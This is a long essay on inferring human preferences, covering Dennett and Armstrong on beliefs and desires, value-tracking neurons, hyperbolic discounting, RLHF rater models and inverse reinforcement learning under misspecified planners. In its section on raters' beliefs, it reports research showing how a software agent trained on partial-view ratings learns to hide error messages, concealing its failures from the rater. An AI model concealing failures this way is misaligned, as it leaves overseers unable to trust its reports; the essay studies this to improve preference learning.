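Paul Churchland denies that beliefs exist, and expects neuroscience to replace talk of them with something better. He compares what a person says to a one-dimensional projection of a four- or five-dimensional solid. If he is right about desires too, an investigator who looked for preferences in a brain would find none. Dennett considers Churchland's prediction a hunch. He agrees that a description of every neuron would predict behaviour more accurately, but thinks it might be too cumbersome for anyone to use. This is a reasonable defence of talking about beliefs when the purpose is prediction, but it matters less to a helper with enough computing power to use the neural description.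 Such a helper could predict what people will do, but would still need to know what to do for them.

Dennett's own view lies between these two. He holds that a pattern is real if someone could use it to describe the data without listing every detail. For example, a picture of 900 dots has a real pattern if "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" is shorter than a list of all the dots.

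He applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these cells that plays chess, though it might need about ten trillion of them. An observer who knows the rule and the state of every cell can predict everything that happens without realising that the cells are playing chess. An observer who does realise this can predict the next move far more easily, by asking what a good player would do. The aim of winning is then a real pattern, although no single cell contains it.

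Richard Rorty, by contrast, thought that such patterns exist only in the minds of those who see them. Dennett replies that astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but nobody has become rich by betting on them. People who bet on each other's beliefs and desires, however, do far better than chance. This shows that everyday psychology captures something real about behaviour, but not that it attributes the right beliefs and desires, since a chess computer that wanted to lose and always chose badly would make the same moves as one that wanted to win and always chose well.

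Dennett also accepts that two conflicting patterns in behaviour can be equally real. Suppose Brown and Jones have both predicted Ella's behaviour well for years, using different accounts of what she believes and wants. Brown now predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he has always allowed for, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one account correct. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Dennett rejects this comparison because Brown and Jones disagree about something important.

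### The preference stance

Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for treating something as a rational agent in order to predict its behaviour. Armstrong's *Preferences as an instinctive stance* describes a more general "preference stance", which does not assume that the agent pursues its preferences rationally.

Armstrong thinks people find two versions of this stance easy. One is to assume everyone is rational, as economists often do when they model large groups. The other is to use our evolved capacity for empathy. People have also applied it to the weather, and so invented gods. "Thor is angry" seems like a simple explanation of thunder because people already know what anger is. Anger would be much more complicated to define from scratch than electromagnetism.

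Armstrong believes the same applies to human preferences. An account of what people want and where they go wrong seems simple to people, but a machine without empathy would find it simpler to assume that people are rational. It could know all of social science and predict people perfectly, yet still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong thinks it would not be wrong.

By Lewis's standard, the machine would be wrong. Its account would give reasons for everything people do, but it would also attribute to them many desires that violate Charity, so it would not describe what they want in the ordinary sense. Armstrong and Lewis therefore disagree about whether common-sense principles are part of what it is to want something or only part of how people interpret each other. Both views imply that the machine needs a source for those principles.

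### A copy of every particle

Readers have asked Armstrong whether someone's preferences could remain uncertain even if a machine simulated every particle in their brain. He answered that they could, because brain states alone do not show which interpretation of the person to choose. One reader objected that people know their own preferences, so a perfect simulation of the brain must contain that information.

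The objection is right that the simulation leaves nothing out, given Lewis's assumption that physically identical people want the same things. But an investigator would still have to find the part of the simulation that corresponds to the person's knowledge of her preferences, and distinguish it from what she fears, imagines or would like others to think she wants. The reader eventually accepted that someone would have to specify which part of the algorithm feels as if it has values. An investigator who found that part would know what the person thinks she wants. This is valuable but fallible evidence, since some people in the choice-blindness experiments sincerely defended choices they had not made.

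Another reader suggested that preferences might be a function of many things in the brain, one that onlookers calculate but the brain itself does not. Dennett offers a useful comparison in the centre of population of the United States, which he defines as the point with as many inhabitants to the north as to the south, and as many to the east as to the west. Nobody has to live there or know where it is, but the inhabitants' locations determine it exactly.

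Knowing where everyone lives does not determine which definition of a country's centre of population to use. The US Census Bureau calculates both a mean centre, the point where a weightless map of the country would balance if every inhabitant weighed the same, and a median centre, which divides the population in half. In 2020 the mean centre was in Missouri and the median centre was in Indiana. More data about where people live would locate both points more precisely, but it would not show which is the true centre.

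If preferences are like this, complete knowledge of a brain would provide all the data, but someone would still have to choose the function. This is more encouraging than Armstrong's result may sound, because the function could be fairly short and apply to everybody. Armstrong makes a similar point in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, arguing that if researchers could extract the assumptions people use to interpret each other, they could infer anyone's values, whereas learning one person's values would not give them anyone else's.

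In a discussion of that post, he says he would look in a brain for what he calls proto-preferences. These are partial models of real or imagined situations in which the person marks some outcomes as better or worse than others. Finding them would avoid the theorem, since two algorithms that behave identically can still contain different models. He acknowledges that this would also require the normative assumption that the marks correspond to what the person really wants.

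A commenter pointed out that an investigator who found marks of better and worse in a brain would need to know whose judgements they represented. When a woman thinks about what her friend wants, her brain models the friend, including the friend's idea of what is better or worse. An investigator who mistook that idea for the woman's own would attribute the friend's tastes to her. The commenter also predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to be able to find people's mental models within ten years. Armstrong conceded that, for the moment, this use of neuroscience was mainly science fiction.

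### Neurons that track value

Neuroscientists have nevertheless found signals that resemble the scores in a reward function. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while the monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. The researchers used these choices to calculate what each juice was worth to the monkey. For example, if a monkey chose one drop of juice A as often as four drops of juice B, they counted a drop of A as worth four of B.

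The activity of some neurons varied with the value of one of the juices on offer. Other neurons tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and others indicated which juice it chose. Their activity did not depend on where the offers appeared or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose, so they were not just preparing a particular movement.

This is some of the best evidence that a brain contains something like a reward function. But to identify neurons that tracked value, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad first had to know what the juices were worth to the monkeys, which they inferred from the monkeys' choices. They would have given the same label to a neuron that tracked how strongly a habit drew the monkey towards a juice. In 2020 Padoa-Schioppa and other colleagues showed that electrically stimulating this region could change monkeys' choices, so the signals seem to influence what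 a monkey chooses, but a habit would also influence its choices.

An investigator also cannot assume that all such signals are in one place. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience laboratories, published recordings of 621,733 neurons across 279 brain areas in 139 mice making simple decisions for a reward. Responses to the reward were widespread, and activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. These recordings give little support to the idea of a separate module for preferences, although many areas may only receive signals that a few others produce.

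### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge and his colleagues have shown that signs of liking a food and signs of wanting it, which usually occur together, can occur separately. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, and human babies react similarly. Berridge uses these reactions to measure how much an animal likes a taste. Researchers measure how much it wants the food by how readily it approaches or works for it. "Wanting" in this sense is an urge and doesn't require a plan.

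When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped eating voluntarily and would have starved without tube-feeding, but they still reacted to sugar as if they liked it. Mice with a mutation that increased their dopamine ran to a sweet reward faster than ordinary mice, but did not seem to like it more. Berridge and Terry Robinson propose a similar explanation for addiction, in which drugs make the brain's wanting system more sensitive, so addicts can want a drug more and more without liking it more.

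If this also applies to food, a complete record of the cake-eater's brain might show a strong urge to eat cake, little pleasure when she eats it, and a considered plan to eat fruit. A helper would serve cake if it acted on the urge and fruit if it acted on the plan. More accurate recordings of each signal would not show which one the helper should act on.

This is harder to dismiss than the perverse anti-optimiser, because people who know her well could reasonably disagree about it. In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong says he would be reluctant to discard any proto-preference, but would give some a very low weight and use people's preferences about their own preferences to help resolve conflicts. If the woman wishes she did not crave cake, the craving would count for less. The rule is attractive, but it assumes that her wish has authority over her craving, which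 a brain recording could not establish.

### How many labels are needed

Armstrong thinks access to the inside of a brain would make it easier to infer preferences, because researchers could identify one part as a pleasure centre and another as involved in retrieving information. They would still need labelled examples, but probably fewer.

His diagram of an agent shows how few labels an investigator might need. Once she has identified the action selector, she can confuse only "beliefs" and "preferences", so one correct label settles both. But this works only if she knows where the modules begin and end and that there is one for each label, which nobody knows about the human brain.

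Research on decoding speech from brain activity supports both parts of Armstrong's claim. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded inner speech in people with severe paralysis who had electrodes in their motor cortex. They asked participants to imagine saying particular words, and trained a program on the resulting brain activity. The program could then decode imagined sentences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, getting up to 74% of the words right. It learned to recognise speech sounds and used a language model to turn them into likely sentences, so the researchers did not need an example of every sentence. But they did need to know what participants were imagining during training.

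Inner speech is relatively easy to label because a researcher can ask someone to imagine a particular word, but she cannot make someone prefer cake by asking. To train a decoder of preferences, she would have to label brain recordings using what people choose, what they report or how they react. When all three agree, the labels are probably good enough, and the decoder might eventually help people who can no longer speak or move. When they disagree, as they may for the cake-eater, the researcher first has to decide which one to treat as the woman's preference.

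## Putting a model of human error into a value-learning system

A designer can decide in advance how to treat such disagreements by specifying a planner, which is a model of how people choose, including their errors. The machine then looks for the reward function that, combined with this planner, best reproduces the behaviour it has observed. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the planner is no longer unknown, but the answer depends on whether the designer described people correctly.

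### What the usual default treats as noise

Most designers use a very simple planner. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the three most common. One always picks the best action, another is noisily rational, and the third, causal entropy maximisation, trades off collecting reward against acting as randomly as possible. All three describe someone who pursues what she wants, with or without random slips.

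Noisy rationality is also the default when a machine learns from comparisons, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two outputs, such as two answers to a question, and pick the better one. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score the machine is trying to learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this is a binary logit, a model economists use for choices between two options. If A scores one point more than B, a rater should pick A 73% of the time, and the formula treats the other 27% as slips.

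*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two patterns that break this assumption. One is a cycle. Suppose a rater picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time, because a different quality stands out in each pair. The three score differences (A − B, B − C and C − A) must add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which models the rater's consistent pattern as noise.

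The other pattern is disagreement between raters. Suppose 60 raters each pick the blunt answer 90% of the time and 40 raters each pick the polite one 90% of the time. In the pooled data, the blunt answer wins 58% of comparisons, so the machine infers that people prefer it by 0.3 points. No rater has this preference, since each prefers one answer by 2.2 points. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a pooled score also depends on which comparisons people happened to make and how the designer fitted the model, so it is not a neutral "human preference".

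Designers usually give the reliability parameter β a single fixed value. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering it where they expect bias, so that the machine draws weaker conclusions from those answers. However, as long as β stays positive, the machine still takes whatever people choose most often to be what they want most. Lowering β therefore can't correct an error that people make most of the time.

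### A snack on the way home

Suppose a woman passes a shop every evening. A snack from the shop gives her +4 when she eats it and −6 one step later, when she feels ill. Going without gives her 0. She divides any delayed amount by (1 + delay), a simple case of hyperbolic discounting, so the snack's value to her depends on when she considers it.

| When she considers it | Pleasure | Illness | Total |
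|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps before the shop | 4/3 = 1.33 | −6/4 = −1.50 | −0.17 |
| One step before | 4/2 = 2 | −6/3 = −2 | 0 |
| At the shop | 4 | −6/2 = −3 | +1 |
| Without discounting | 4 | −6 | −2 |

Two steps away from the shop, she would rather avoid the snack, but once there she usually eats it. If β = 1, she eats it on 73% of evenings. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the snack is worth +1 to her, and a helper relying on this inference would stock her kitchen with it.

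A learner that models her discounting can do better, but only if it sees more than her behaviour at the shop. That behaviour shows only that the pleasure plus half the later effect equals 1. A pleasure of +4 followed by −6 fits, but so do +1 followed by nothing and nothing followed by +2. Suppose that two steps before the shop she can place an order she can't cancel, and that she does so on 46% of evenings. The snack must then be worth −0.17 to her at that distance. Only +4 and −6 fit both observations, so the learner can conclude that eating the snack is a habit she regrets.

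Her change of mind is informative because someone who discounts exponentially could never show it. Such a person multiplies every amount by the same factor for each step of delay. Moving the snack further away then shrinks the pleasure and the illness by the same proportion, so the total never changes sign.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the difficulty is general. When people discount hyperbolically, their behaviour usually doesn't reveal enough about their reward function to identify the best policy under it. The order placed in advance helps because it adds a kind of choice that the walk past the shop doesn't include.

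Even a learner that has recovered +4 and −6 needs a reason to judge the purchase by the undiscounted total of −2. The woman at the shop could reply that she is the one who is hungry, and that the snack is worth +1 to her. Calling her purchase a mistake assumes that the later moment should count as much as the present one. Many people would accept this normative assumption, but it does not come from her behaviour.

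### Temptation and false belief in one model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) made an early attempt to build such a learner in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They were concerned about people like the daily smoker who wishes to quit.

Their planner chooses with noisy rationality, but divides the value of an outcome at delay d by (1 + kd), where k measures how strongly the person discounts. They distinguish naive planners from sophisticated ones. A naive planner expects to weigh things in the future as she does now, so she is surprised when she gives in. A sophisticated planner predicts her own change of mind and plans around it. On the way home, the naive planner walks past the shop intending to buy nothing, while the sophisticated one takes another street if the detour lowers her utility by less than 0.17.

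The researchers give the example of a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café, passes the second donut branch and stops there. Her path makes little sense whichever food she prefers, because the other branch was closer to where she started. The model infers that she either chooses very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the donuts, since she set out for it, but not much more, since she gave in. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the second donut branch, which suggests she is sophisticated.

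As in other forms of inverse planning, the learner considers the person's beliefs at the same time. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have taken the long route because she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people who had already seen Alice or Beth choose the café twice rated four explanations of her latest path. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier episodes. The model and the judges agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation, and both favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation. Temptation becomes the natural explanation only when observers already have some idea of what the person prefers.

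In the third experiment, 50 participants saw someone choose the donut store twice and take the long route to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts. The researchers' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought so too.

These two numbers are less comparable than they look, because one is the model's confidence and the other is the share of people who gave a particular answer. The 54% also had a reported margin of error of 7 points, so the range includes an even split. Still, the result shows that many people don't just count choices, which casts doubt on the simpler model. The standard for comparison is again other people's judgement, and Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better one.

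### Learning the error from data

Building the wrong bias into a value-learning system can be worse than building in none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She probably underestimated the work. A learner that can explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys the late nights, and a machine trying to help her might then delete her draft so that she can write it again.

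The researchers therefore tried to learn the planner too. They represented it as a neural network that takes a maze and a reward function and returns a policy. Because they could adjust both the network and the rewards by gradient descent, they could fit either one to a demonstrator's behaviour while holding the other fixed, or fit both at once.

The researchers assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar mazes, but they need one of two further assumptions to rule out a planner that always minimises reward. In one version, they assume that the demonstrator's rewards are known in 7,000 mazes, train the network to model the planner on those, and then use it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. In the other, they assume no known rewards but take the demonstrator to be close to optimal, so they train the network to imitate a perfect planner before training it on the demonstrator's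 behaviour.

The demonstrators were simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids, so their true rewards were known. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or inconsistent over time. Each type also had a version that added random noise to its choices. The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards. The last column shows how often each method predicted the perfect demonstrator's next move when the walls had changed.

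| Method | Reward, average over all demonstrators | Reward, perfect demonstrator | Moves predicted, perfect demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, learns both, starts near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
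| Network, learns both, no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner, not learned | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But when the demonstrator was perfect, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned networks recovered about 87% because they only approximate planning. The researchers concluded that this loss outweighed the gain from adapting to biases, and recommended a middle ground between learning the whole planner and specifying it all by hand.

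In the last two rows, the method without a starting assumption predicted the perfect demonstrator's moves best but recovered almost none of its rewards, while the exact planner predicted worst and recovered the most. A maze often has several equally good moves, so the prediction scores are hard to interpret on their own. Still, anyone who chose between these methods by prediction score would have picked the one that learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

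The exact planner recovered a surprisingly high 87% to 99% of the reward from biased demonstrators whose choices contained no noise. To explain similar results with the networks, the researchers suggest that if the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, a learner that assumes perfect planning can find it too, however odd the route. Random noise reduced performance much more. The exact planner recovered only 8.7% of the reward from a demonstrator who was unbiased but noisy. These mazes are a mild test of systematic error because a biased demonstrator can still reach the best square, whereas the woman who eats the snack never reaches the outcome that is best for her.

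Later work has continued to specify particular mechanisms by hand. For example, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds the limits of attention to the model of the planner.

### How wrong the model can be

Every written planner will be wrong to some extent, so designers need to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate treat this as a question about two planners. The person acts according to g, but the learner believes she acts according to f. Given unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function R_H that satisfies

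f(R_H) = g(R*)

where R* is the true reward function. The learner's assumption is robust if R_H is always close enough to R*. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate considered two meanings of "close enough". The weaker one requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

By the weaker standard, noisy rationality works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, whatever else she does. This gives a precise meaning to the idea that some errors are only noise. It doesn't work for the woman in the shop, because she usually does what is worse for her by the undiscounted total.

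By the stronger standard, it tolerates only a wrong value of β. Suppose someone picks tea 50% of the time, coffee 30% and juice 20%, although she likes juice better than coffee. The learner correctly infers that she likes tea best, but it ranks coffee above juice. If the tea runs out, a helper that relies on this ranking will bring her coffee instead of juice.

The assumption of perfect rationality is not robust to any error by either standard. None of the three usual planners is robust to a wrong discount rate or to a wrong model of what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate found the discount-rate result surprising, since designers often choose that rate rather arbitrarily.

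These results require exact agreement, so they don't show how bad the errors are. In the snack example, suppose the learner divides delayed amounts by (1 + 2 × delay) instead of (1 + delay). From the same two observations, it infers about +2.6 now and −4.8 later. Both numbers are wrong, but the total is −2.2, so the learner still concludes that she is better off without the snack.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the planner leads to a small error in the reward. They represented the reward as a list of numbers, θ, and compared the planner with the person's real behaviour using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

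Hong and colleagues begin with a negative result. When actions are continuous, as in steering a car, then for any planner and any set of observations there is a demonstrator who differs from that planner by as little as one likes, yet leaves the learner with a squared error in θ of more than half the largest possible value. They construct this demonstrator by making her far too likely to take exactly the actions in the data and leaving her behaviour otherwise almost unchanged. They think real people are unlikely to err in this way, which seems right.

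Their positive result is

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

so the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the planner. It requires the probability of each action to depend on θ in a well-behaved way, called strong log-concavity, and c measures how strongly this holds. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a reward increases, it must not become attractive again as the reward increases further. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never lead her to choose vanilla. But Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails, and they warn that anyone who relies on the bound when it doesn't apply could make catastrophic errors without knowing it.

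An error that grows in proportion can also be very large. For short-sighted people, their bound on the average KL divergence is

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ′ − γ| / ((1 − γ′)(1 − γ))

where γ is the person's discount factor and γ′ is the one the learner assumes. With two actions, a largest reward of 1, and factors of 0.9 and 0.99, this comes to 360. The theorem then says almost nothing about how accurate the learner will be.

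The experiments are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues simulated short-sighted and overconfident demonstrators in three small mazes. In a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated demonstrators who misjudged their engines or were still learning. Small errors in the planner led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing the landing game. These players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they reached the pad. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them and tested planners ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The closer the planner came to the human players, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

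In these experiments, the learner had to infer only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. Each planner in the series was also closer to the truth than the one before. A designer who adds a bias to a planner doesn't know whether the change makes it more accurate, and in the example of the student's late nights it made the planner less accurate.

Skalse and Abate returned to the problem in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They object that numerical distance is a poor measure of how much two reward functions disagree. A reward function that gives fruit +0.01 and cake −0.01 is very close to one that gives the reverse, but the two rank the meals in opposite order. Rewards of +1 for fruit and −1 for cake are far from +100 and −100, though both pairs give the higher reward to fruit. Skalse and Abate instead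 use a measure that first removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, and that equals zero only if the rankings are identical. They conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function".

The two groups' findings can both be true. Skalse and Abate ask what a designer can guarantee for every reward function a person might have, while the experiments show what happened with a few simple ones. Skalse and Abate noted in their earlier paper that some of their negative results disappear if the designer knows enough about the reward in advance. For example, a wrong discount rate does no harm if only one step in the environment carries any reward. The reward for landing a spacecraft on a pad is closer to that case than the reward for running someone's household.

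Later research has studied particular kinds of error, including those people make while still learning a task, as one of the simulated demonstrators was with the landing game. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) developed a theory for such learners in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They assume only that the learner's mistakes become negligible on average or that she gradually approaches noisy rationality. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring her preferences and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

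### Errors that reveal more than good decisions

A learner can infer more from a mistake than from a good decision if it models the mistake correctly. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which one she wants more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. A learner that models her as an optimist can infer which reward she wants more, but one that models her as rational may infer that she doesn't mind falling in.

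Uncertainty can help in a similar way. Almost any doctor who knows whether a patient has an infection will treat only if there is one, so her decision reveals little about her priorities. But if she is unsure and starts treatment once the probability of infection reaches 30%, she must consider a missed infection about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, since 0.7/0.3 is about 2.3. According to Laidlaw and Russell's *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), a learner has to observe decisions close to this kind of threshold to identify someone's preferences exactly.

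However, these are also the hardest decisions for people to make. Other researchers had designed systems that ask people the questions they are most certain about, because these are easier to answer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* describes this as a trade-off between making the decision easy for the person and making her preferences easy to identify. It also assumes that she handles probabilities correctly. If the doctor overestimates how common the infection is, the system will infer the wrong priorities from her threshold.

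### What raters believe

A rater who compares two outputs can be perfectly consistent and still mislead the system because of what she believes about them. She may have seen only part of what the system did. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024), a software agent installs a driver and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages, so an empty log may mean either that nothing went wrong or that the agent hid a failure.

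Suppose the rater would give a success +1 and a failure −5, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has failed when the log is empty. She then rates an empty log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. An agent that fails gets −5 if it shows the error and 0.4 if it hides it. If the machine learns from her ratings without modelling her belief, it will value hiding a failure 5.4 points above reporting it, even though she doesn't want failures hidden.

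A designer who knew the rater's belief could correct for it. From the score of 0.4, the probability of 10% and the score of −5 for a visible failure, the machine could work out that a real success is worth +1. But it would have to get the probability from somewhere, and the probability may differ between kinds of log. The rater might be more suspicious of a completely empty log than of one that is empty only after a successful first step.

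Raters also have beliefs about what a system can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who sees a clip of each may prefer the cliff road if she expects the car to drive perfectly from then on. If the car makes mistakes, training on her answer could lead it to take the cliff road and fall off.

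There are three ways to model her answer. In the oldest, she adds up the rewards in each clip. In another, she judges how good each action was, assuming that the car drives perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues propose a third, in which she assumes that the car will drive as well as she believes it can. They illustrate this with a choice between a safe action that gives 0 and a risky action that leads to a second choice, where the agent can win 10 or lose 10. If the rater believes that the agent will win 80% of the time, the risky action is worth +6 to her and she prefers it. If the agent actually wins only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −2.

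They prove that, in a simplified setting, misjudging one action by δ lowers the trained agent's performance by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. In their study, human raters' beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. Their simulations also showed that raters often do better when they don't assume the agent is perfect. Raters do best when they believe the agent is as capable as the best one that training on their answers could produce, but they can seldom know how capable that is.

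This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn preferences as well as train a good driver. A rater who distrusts the car gives the same answers as one who dislikes cliffs. Once the car has improved, the rater who distrusted it would happily take the cliff road, but the machine may have recorded that she dislikes that road.

Designers can also try to change the rater to fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested giving people the information needed to apply the assumed formula, training them to follow it, and changing the wording of the question. All three made people's answers fit the formula better, although the wording had a significant effect only for some formulas and settings. The first method is a proof of concept, because it requires the designer to know the reward function already.

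This is a sensible way to reduce error when people are paid to compare outputs. It assumes that training changes how raters express what they want, but not what they want. If a rater avoids the cliff road because she can't bear to watch it, and her training teaches her to count only minutes and crashes, her answers will fit the formula better but reflect what she wants less accurately. Some machines learn from everyday behaviour instead, and a designer can't train people in this way for everyday life.

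### Comparing what people do with what they approve of

Another proposal is to treat a person's behaviour and her approval as two signals with different biases. The machine watches what she does and asks whether she approves of what she did or of plans it suggests. Temptation, for example, affects her strongly at the shop but probably much less when she looks back over the week. The difference between the signals could show the machine where her behaviour is biased, without a designer having to list every bias in advance.

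For a single option, the proposal amounts to two equations:

value shown by action = what she wants + bias in action
value shown by approval = what she wants + bias in approval

Suppose her purchases imply that the snack is worth +1, and her approval implies −2. These two equations have three unknowns, the snack's true value to her and the bias in each signal, so they show only that the biases differ by 3. She may value the snack at −2 and give in to temptation at the shop, or she may value it at +1 and disapprove of it only because she would like to seem disciplined. Each further signal, such as her expression as she eats, adds an equation but also another unknown bias, so there is always one more unknown than there are equations.

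If, across many choices, her approval and her behaviour differ only for things with delayed costs, and differ more as the delay grows, a single discount rate could explain all the differences much more simply than a separate bias for every purchase. But a woman who wants to seem prudent might show a similar pattern, so someone still has to say which signal to trust for which kinds of choice. "Trust her approval over her behaviour when the cost comes later" is a normative assumption, but it is short, applies to thousands of choices, and she could be asked to confirm it.

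Comparing the two signals won't reveal an error that both contain. If she doesn't know that the snack makes her ill, she will both buy it and approve of it. A rater who approves of an empty log, without knowing that it conceals a failure, will also install the software on her own computer. The comparison is more likely to reveal prejudice, because many people disapprove of discrimination that they themselves practise. Experiments are needed to find out how often the two signals differ, and whether the differences are large enough to change what a machine would do. When the signals differ, the machine could at least ask the person about the choice before acting on either one.

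## Teaching a machine the psychological labels people use

A designer could give a machine one rule of human psychology, such as to trust a woman's approval over her behaviour when the bad consequences come later. But people rely on more rules than anyone could list. They find it easy to judge particular cases, so they could instead tell the machine that a purchase was a mistake, that a woman is angry, or that a man failed at what he was trying to do. The machine would then have to work out the scheme behind these judgements and apply it to new cases.

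Armstrong suggested this in 2020, before most people had used a language model. These models now learn from far more human judgements than a designer could collect, so there is some evidence about how well the idea works.

### Assumptions that restrict the labels

Armstrong calls the inputs to this approach structural assumptions. They can concern an agent's preferences, beliefs or other parts. One such assumption is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Suppose an investigator has the unlabelled program of the robot that clears café tables, and two of its modules take in observations and pass something on to a third. One of the two changes whenever a customer stands up, while the other has barely changed in a year. Given the assumption, she labels the first "beliefs" and the second "preferences", and can no longer swap the labels. The assumption also rules out the account in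 which "preferences" is only a wire that relays observations, because the signal on the wire changes as fast as the observations do.

This assumption is not enough by itself, because the robot's map of the café is a belief that barely changes, and a person's preference for soup over salad may change with the weather. Armstrong would therefore keep adding assumptions until only clear preferences fit the concept. He suggests that sudden changes in preferences accompany large personal crises, and that red faces and shouting indicate anger. He would also add judgments about particular cases, such as "this behaviour shows a bias".

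He thinks someone has to supply these assumptions because a machine won't find the categories by looking for patterns in unlabelled behaviour. In the first part of *Learning human preferences*, he considers variables that a machine could compute from a person's policy in some simple or natural way. If each variable usually reflected only preferences or only biases, the machine could separate the two without labels, which the theorem rules out. He concludes that such variables will typically mix the two. He expects the same of the variables found by principal component analysis, a standard method that summarises data by the few dimensions along which they vary most.

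This conclusion goes further than the theorem. A machine might sort the influences on a woman's behaviour into two clean groups and still not know which group contains her preferences. One label would then be enough to tell it which. The theorem implies that the machine needs labels, but how many it needs depends on how mixed the groups are, which the theorem does not specify.

### Few labels or very many

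In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a machine needs only a small set of labels to form its own categories of preference, belief and bias, and these turn out to be close to the ones people use. The set might include an example of anchoring labelled as a bias, and the statement that people are at least weakly rational. Programmers might also supply labels without noticing, as in the example of the clickbait detector.

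Separating someone's preferences from her biases may require a great deal of information, but Armstrong argues that a few labels could be enough because they could let a machine learn from other sources, such as psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels. Without labels, a machine can treat a whole library as more human behaviour to predict. One of the simplest explanations of a paper about weakness of will is that its author rationally chose to write it, much as a dishonest politician chooses what to say in a speech. Once the labels have given the machine a rough idea of what a preference is, it can treat the paper as information about preferences and use it to improve that idea.

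In the pessimistic scenario, the categories are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong's *Anchoring vs Taste* describes someone who watches a film scene and then says how much he would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one version, a character spins a wheel that lands on £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character bites into the bar and reveals whether it contains nuts. The viewer offers £1 if the number is low or the bar is plain, and £3 if the number is high or the bar has nuts. Most people would say that he likes nuts and that the wheel biased him. But in both versions a single detail of the film raises his offer by £2, so his offers don't distinguish a taste from a bias. *Anchoring vs Taste* adds a non-human agent that makes the same offers, but its real preference is for the number on the wheel, and the nuts bias it.

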